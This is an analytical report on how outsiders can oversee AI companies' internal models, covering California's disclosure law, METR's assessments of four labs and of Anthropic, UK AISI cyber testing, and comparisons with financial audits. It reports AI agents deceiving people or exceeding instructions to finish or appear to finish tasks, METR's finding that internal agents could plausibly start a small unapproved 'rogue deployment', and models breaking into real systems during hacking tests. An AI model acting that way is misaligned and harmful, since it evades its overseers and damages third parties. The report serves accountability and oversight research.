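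All these limits on internal use are hard to enforce from outside. Nobody can tell from a company's website whether a model has helped write the training code for its successor, so enforcement would need logs, informants or inspectors. A company that trains a model continuously could also dispute when the waiting period starts. Amodei's plan would partly address this by combining the speed limit with audits and resident evaluators. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

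### What silence means when a company has to report

When reporting is voluntary, outsiders often can't tell whether a company ran a test. In game-theory models of disclosure, this is one of the main reasons a company's silence arouses little suspicion. Requiring companies to run the test removes that doubt. SB 53 removes it only in part, because companies choose their own assessments.

The duty also changes what people can infer from a company's silence, but only if they would otherwise receive the report. California's officials can reasonably ask why a summary doesn't mention an internal model. The public sees nothing whether the summary is alarming or dull, so its estimate shouldn't change unless officials act on the summary or someone leaks it.

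Even for officials, how much a company's silence reveals depends on what the law covers. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a company has a self-replicating system, and then they receive no report of one. If there is a 50% chance that the law's wording covers the system, and a 90% chance that the company would report a covered system, a company with the system would stay silent 55% of the time. Assuming that a company without one always stays silent, the officials' estimate falls to 5.8%.

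| Chance that the law covers the system | Chance that the company reports it if covered | Officials' estimate after silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 100% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.6% |

With these figures, clearer wording in the law would get companies to reveal much more than perfect compliance would. A larger fine might persuade a few more companies to report what the law covers, but it wouldn't make them report a system that falls outside the definition.

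A direct denial is also more credible when a false one is illegal, but readers have to check exactly what the company denied. A company could truthfully say that no critical safety incident had occurred even if a model had copied itself to another machine without hurting anyone.

The public can detect some breaches, such as a large developer releasing a model above California's computing threshold without a transparency report. But people outside the government can't tell when a summary of internal-use risk is missing, because the law doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to publish who has filed one. A list of companies and filing dates would show when a required summary was late, without revealing trade secrets.

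## What outside inspectors have been allowed to see

Disclosure laws mostly give officials a company's own account of its internal models. A few outsiders have tested those models and questioned the staff who use them, which requires the company's permission. Much of what these outsiders have published comes from METR.

### Four companies in one assessment

Evaluators have usually examined one model at a time, around its release, so they could miss systems that a company used only internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that METR decided in autumn 2025 to assess whole companies at regular intervals and combine the results into public reports on the industry. The first of these, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

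The process had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. The company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose.
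5. METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and METR made minor edits after their comments, but they had no right to approve it.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR assessed whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that operates on its own without the company's knowledge or approval. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust. METR also concluded that a company would have found a large rogue deployment if it investigated actively, and could have shut it down if it made this a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

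A rogue deployment doesn't have to involve self-replication. Agents could run without permission on the company's own computers, where the model is already installed, so they wouldn't have to get its parameters past the company's security. The finding therefore doesn't show that any internal model could set up a copy of itself elsewhere.

On AI research automation, METR found that agents did significant engineering work at the companies. Agents finished projects that would take an expert days or weeks, such as rebuilding a program or making code run faster, when progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement. These findings fit the companies' own figures, but the agreement is better evidence of what agents can do than of how staff use them. METR ran its own tests of ability, with six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, but relied on the companies to describe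 how their staff used agents.

METR also considered "noteworthy absences of evidence". Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to finish. But METR knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This absence is stronger evidence than the same absence in published papers, because companies had privately told METR about some incidents. It would still be weak evidence if a company had left out its worst incidents.

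### How METR's concessions affect the result

METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability." A company could withdraw without any announcement at any time before it approved non-public information for the report, so it could read METR's private findings about itself first.

Suppose that 10% of companies would produce an alarming finding and that half of all companies join, regardless of what METR would find. Of those that join, 40% leave if the finding is alarming and 5% otherwise. If METR announced departures, learning that a company had left would raise the estimated chance of an alarming finding there from 10% to 47%. When departures are secret, outsiders know only that the company isn't in the report, which could also mean that it never joined, so the estimate rises to just 13%. For a company that stays, the estimate falls to about 7%. The industry-wide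 judgement may be somewhat too reassuring because it covers only companies that stayed.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public fact. METR noted these changes only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says that companies removed a number of interesting supporting details without the report marking the gaps. Readers can still put reasonable trust in the conclusions, because METR had seen those details when it reached them, but they can infer very little from the absence of a particular fact. The report was mainly about rogue deployment, so a company could have removed a striking figure about how fast its research was going without METR considering the gap important enough to mark.

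METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and says this affected which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices all favour the companies, so the criticisms that remain deserve more trust than the absence of further criticism. They also mean that a reader of the public report probably couldn't tell if one company's agents were much closer than the others' to running their own research.

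### A closer look at Anthropic

METR has published much more about Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The model had done so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that they no longer showed its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR explains in an updated version of the review.

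Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covered Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, which the company had not released. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the danger that such models would act against their developer's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic said. But they thought this was due more to the models' limited capabilities than to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

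Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than a careful outsider would have concluded from the public version. One case can't show that withheld examples are usually worse than published ones, but it is a good reason not to assume they are similar.

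The reviewers also had limited access, working only from the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. The reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks.

The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In public, the company said that AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was consistent with the estimate, but a reader could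 easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR drew on the same access for its November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment. Anthropic showed them data on several stages of training, the computing power each used, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Lorica notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

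Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models' scores could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased internal models don't fit that account, and adding recent ones raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also found that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, even specialists who followed the public evidence closely had underestimated the acceleration.

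Most of the best evidence stayed private. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz infers from this that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

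The redactions matter most for predictions. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is among its most important findings for recursive self-improvement. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see whether METR examined chip supply, the time experiments take or the number of good ideas, or how close any of these was to limiting progress.

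News coverage can leave out still more of the uncertainty. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

### Better terms for inspectors

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and the company encourages its employees to talk to them as colleagues.

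Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes under this arrangement. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

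| Inspection | What METR saw | What the company could keep out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four companies, February to March 2026 | Strongest internal models, and information about their use | Any non-public fact; a company could also leave before approving any |
| Anthropic's case on misalignment, October 2026 | Internal version of the risk report | Any part of the review or all of it, though it removed nothing |
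| Speed of Anthropic's research, August to October 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Any non-public information; it removed most of the strongest evidence |
| Anthropic's terms announced in October 2026 | Internal tools, much as the company's own risk staff do | Information in categories set in advance |

METR published the November assessment three weeks after the announcement, but Anthropic still had the right to redact any non-public information from it, so the narrower terms are largely untested. Even redactions limited to model architecture could hide a lot. If agents discovered a much more efficient model design, METR might be able to report that something important had happened but not describe the design.

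Preparing material for outside inspectors can also lead a company to discover incidents it had missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Until then, the company could have truthfully told an official that it knew of only three. Staff then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

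### Whether METR has repeated the industry assessment

METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company process in late 2026. On 5 December, METR's home page featured its Anthropic assessment and an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but no second industry-wide report. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, doesn't include one either, but this is almost no evidence because the list also omits the first report. METR most likely hasn't published a second assessment of several large companies, since one would have attracted a lot of attention.

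The public judgement about four companies therefore describes models from almost nine months earlier. If time horizons kept doubling every three and a half months, by December the best internal models could handle tasks more than five times as long. METR warned in its report that its conclusion would not stay valid for long.

### What government testers see

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can test models in conditions that ordinary customers can't reproduce. It tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability on a version without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. A model with safeguards may refuse a task it could do, and the test would then measure the safeguards instead of the model's ability.

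AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report on 4 August, and Anthropic published its analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), eleven weeks later. AISI has stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

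The incident report is good evidence that a government tester can publish an embarrassing result about a named company's model, but much weaker evidence about how Anthropic uses the model. AISI ran Mythos 5 on its own test, so it learned what the model could do and how it behaved there. Someone would have to go inside the company to find out whether the model was choosing training experiments.

Pre-release tests leave out models that a company never intends to release. METR published summaries of its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but a research agent that a developer builds only for its own use has no release to prompt such a test. AISI, which also tests models, is one of METR's funders and partners, so agreement between the two is slightly less persuasive than agreement between unconnected testers.

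### How this differs from an audit

Regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to these supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any of METR's authority.

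Gyges also compares METR with financial auditors, who must meet legal standards of independence. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company being audited would generally have a conflict of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that some of those people are hosted at the same shared research centre where METR works. METR compares better on funding, because companies pay their financial auditors, while METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use large amounts of free computing from those companies.

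METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, as Gyges points out, but it can still inform the public, and it has twice publicly disputed how Anthropic presented its research automation. METR's lack of authority would matter more if its findings were so bad that Anthropic would rather end the arrangement. None of METR's published reviews of Anthropic has tested this, because each either broadly agreed that catastrophic risk was low or said only that Anthropic hadn't proved it was low.

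Even with legal powers, METR would still differ from a financial auditor, who checks a company's figures against detailed accounting rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature because they don't make standardised claims that can be cleanly verified or falsified. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. The auditors that companies have promised to hire by the end of December under the White House accord will have the same problem. Anthropic's claim about a factor of two was unusually easy to check, but the company and METR still disagreed about how to describe a figure of 1.97.

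Outside inspectors also have limited capacity. In August, METR announced about $71 million in new commitments from donors, but *The situation we are in* quotes a statement describing METR and similar organisations as "woefully under-resourced" compared with the scale and pace of AI development. They have to build new tests, respond to companies' claims and carry out the assessments that companies and governments request. Secrecy makes that work harder to share. Under METR's confidentiality rules, only researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026).

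### What inspectors can and can't find out

Inspectors can establish how much better a company's internal models are than its public ones on a given date, which outsiders can't determine by counting chips or employees. They can compare a public claim with the private estimate behind it. With access to logs, they could also check whether a person approved each large training run, how much computing power went to experiments that AI agents proposed, and whether anyone ever asked a model to modify its own parameters.

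Outside inspectors are less able to explain why progress has sped up. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration remained tentative even after eleven weeks with internal data. Nobody can rerun the same year at the same company without agents. Inspectors also can't be sure how a model behaves when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and they learn nothing about companies that don't let them in.

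A small secret project would also be hard to find. If ten people in a company of 5,000 were working on a self-modifying system, inspectors who interviewed 15 employees at random would have about a 3% chance of meeting any of the ten. Inspectors do choose people whose work seems relevant, and records of computing use might reveal the project. But they would have to know which records to request, and the company could refuse.

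Congress could demand answers that a voluntary inspector can't. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants lawmakers to see METR's unredacted report. They would then have the evidence on bottlenecks that the public version leaves out, and could ask about projects that METR never learned of.
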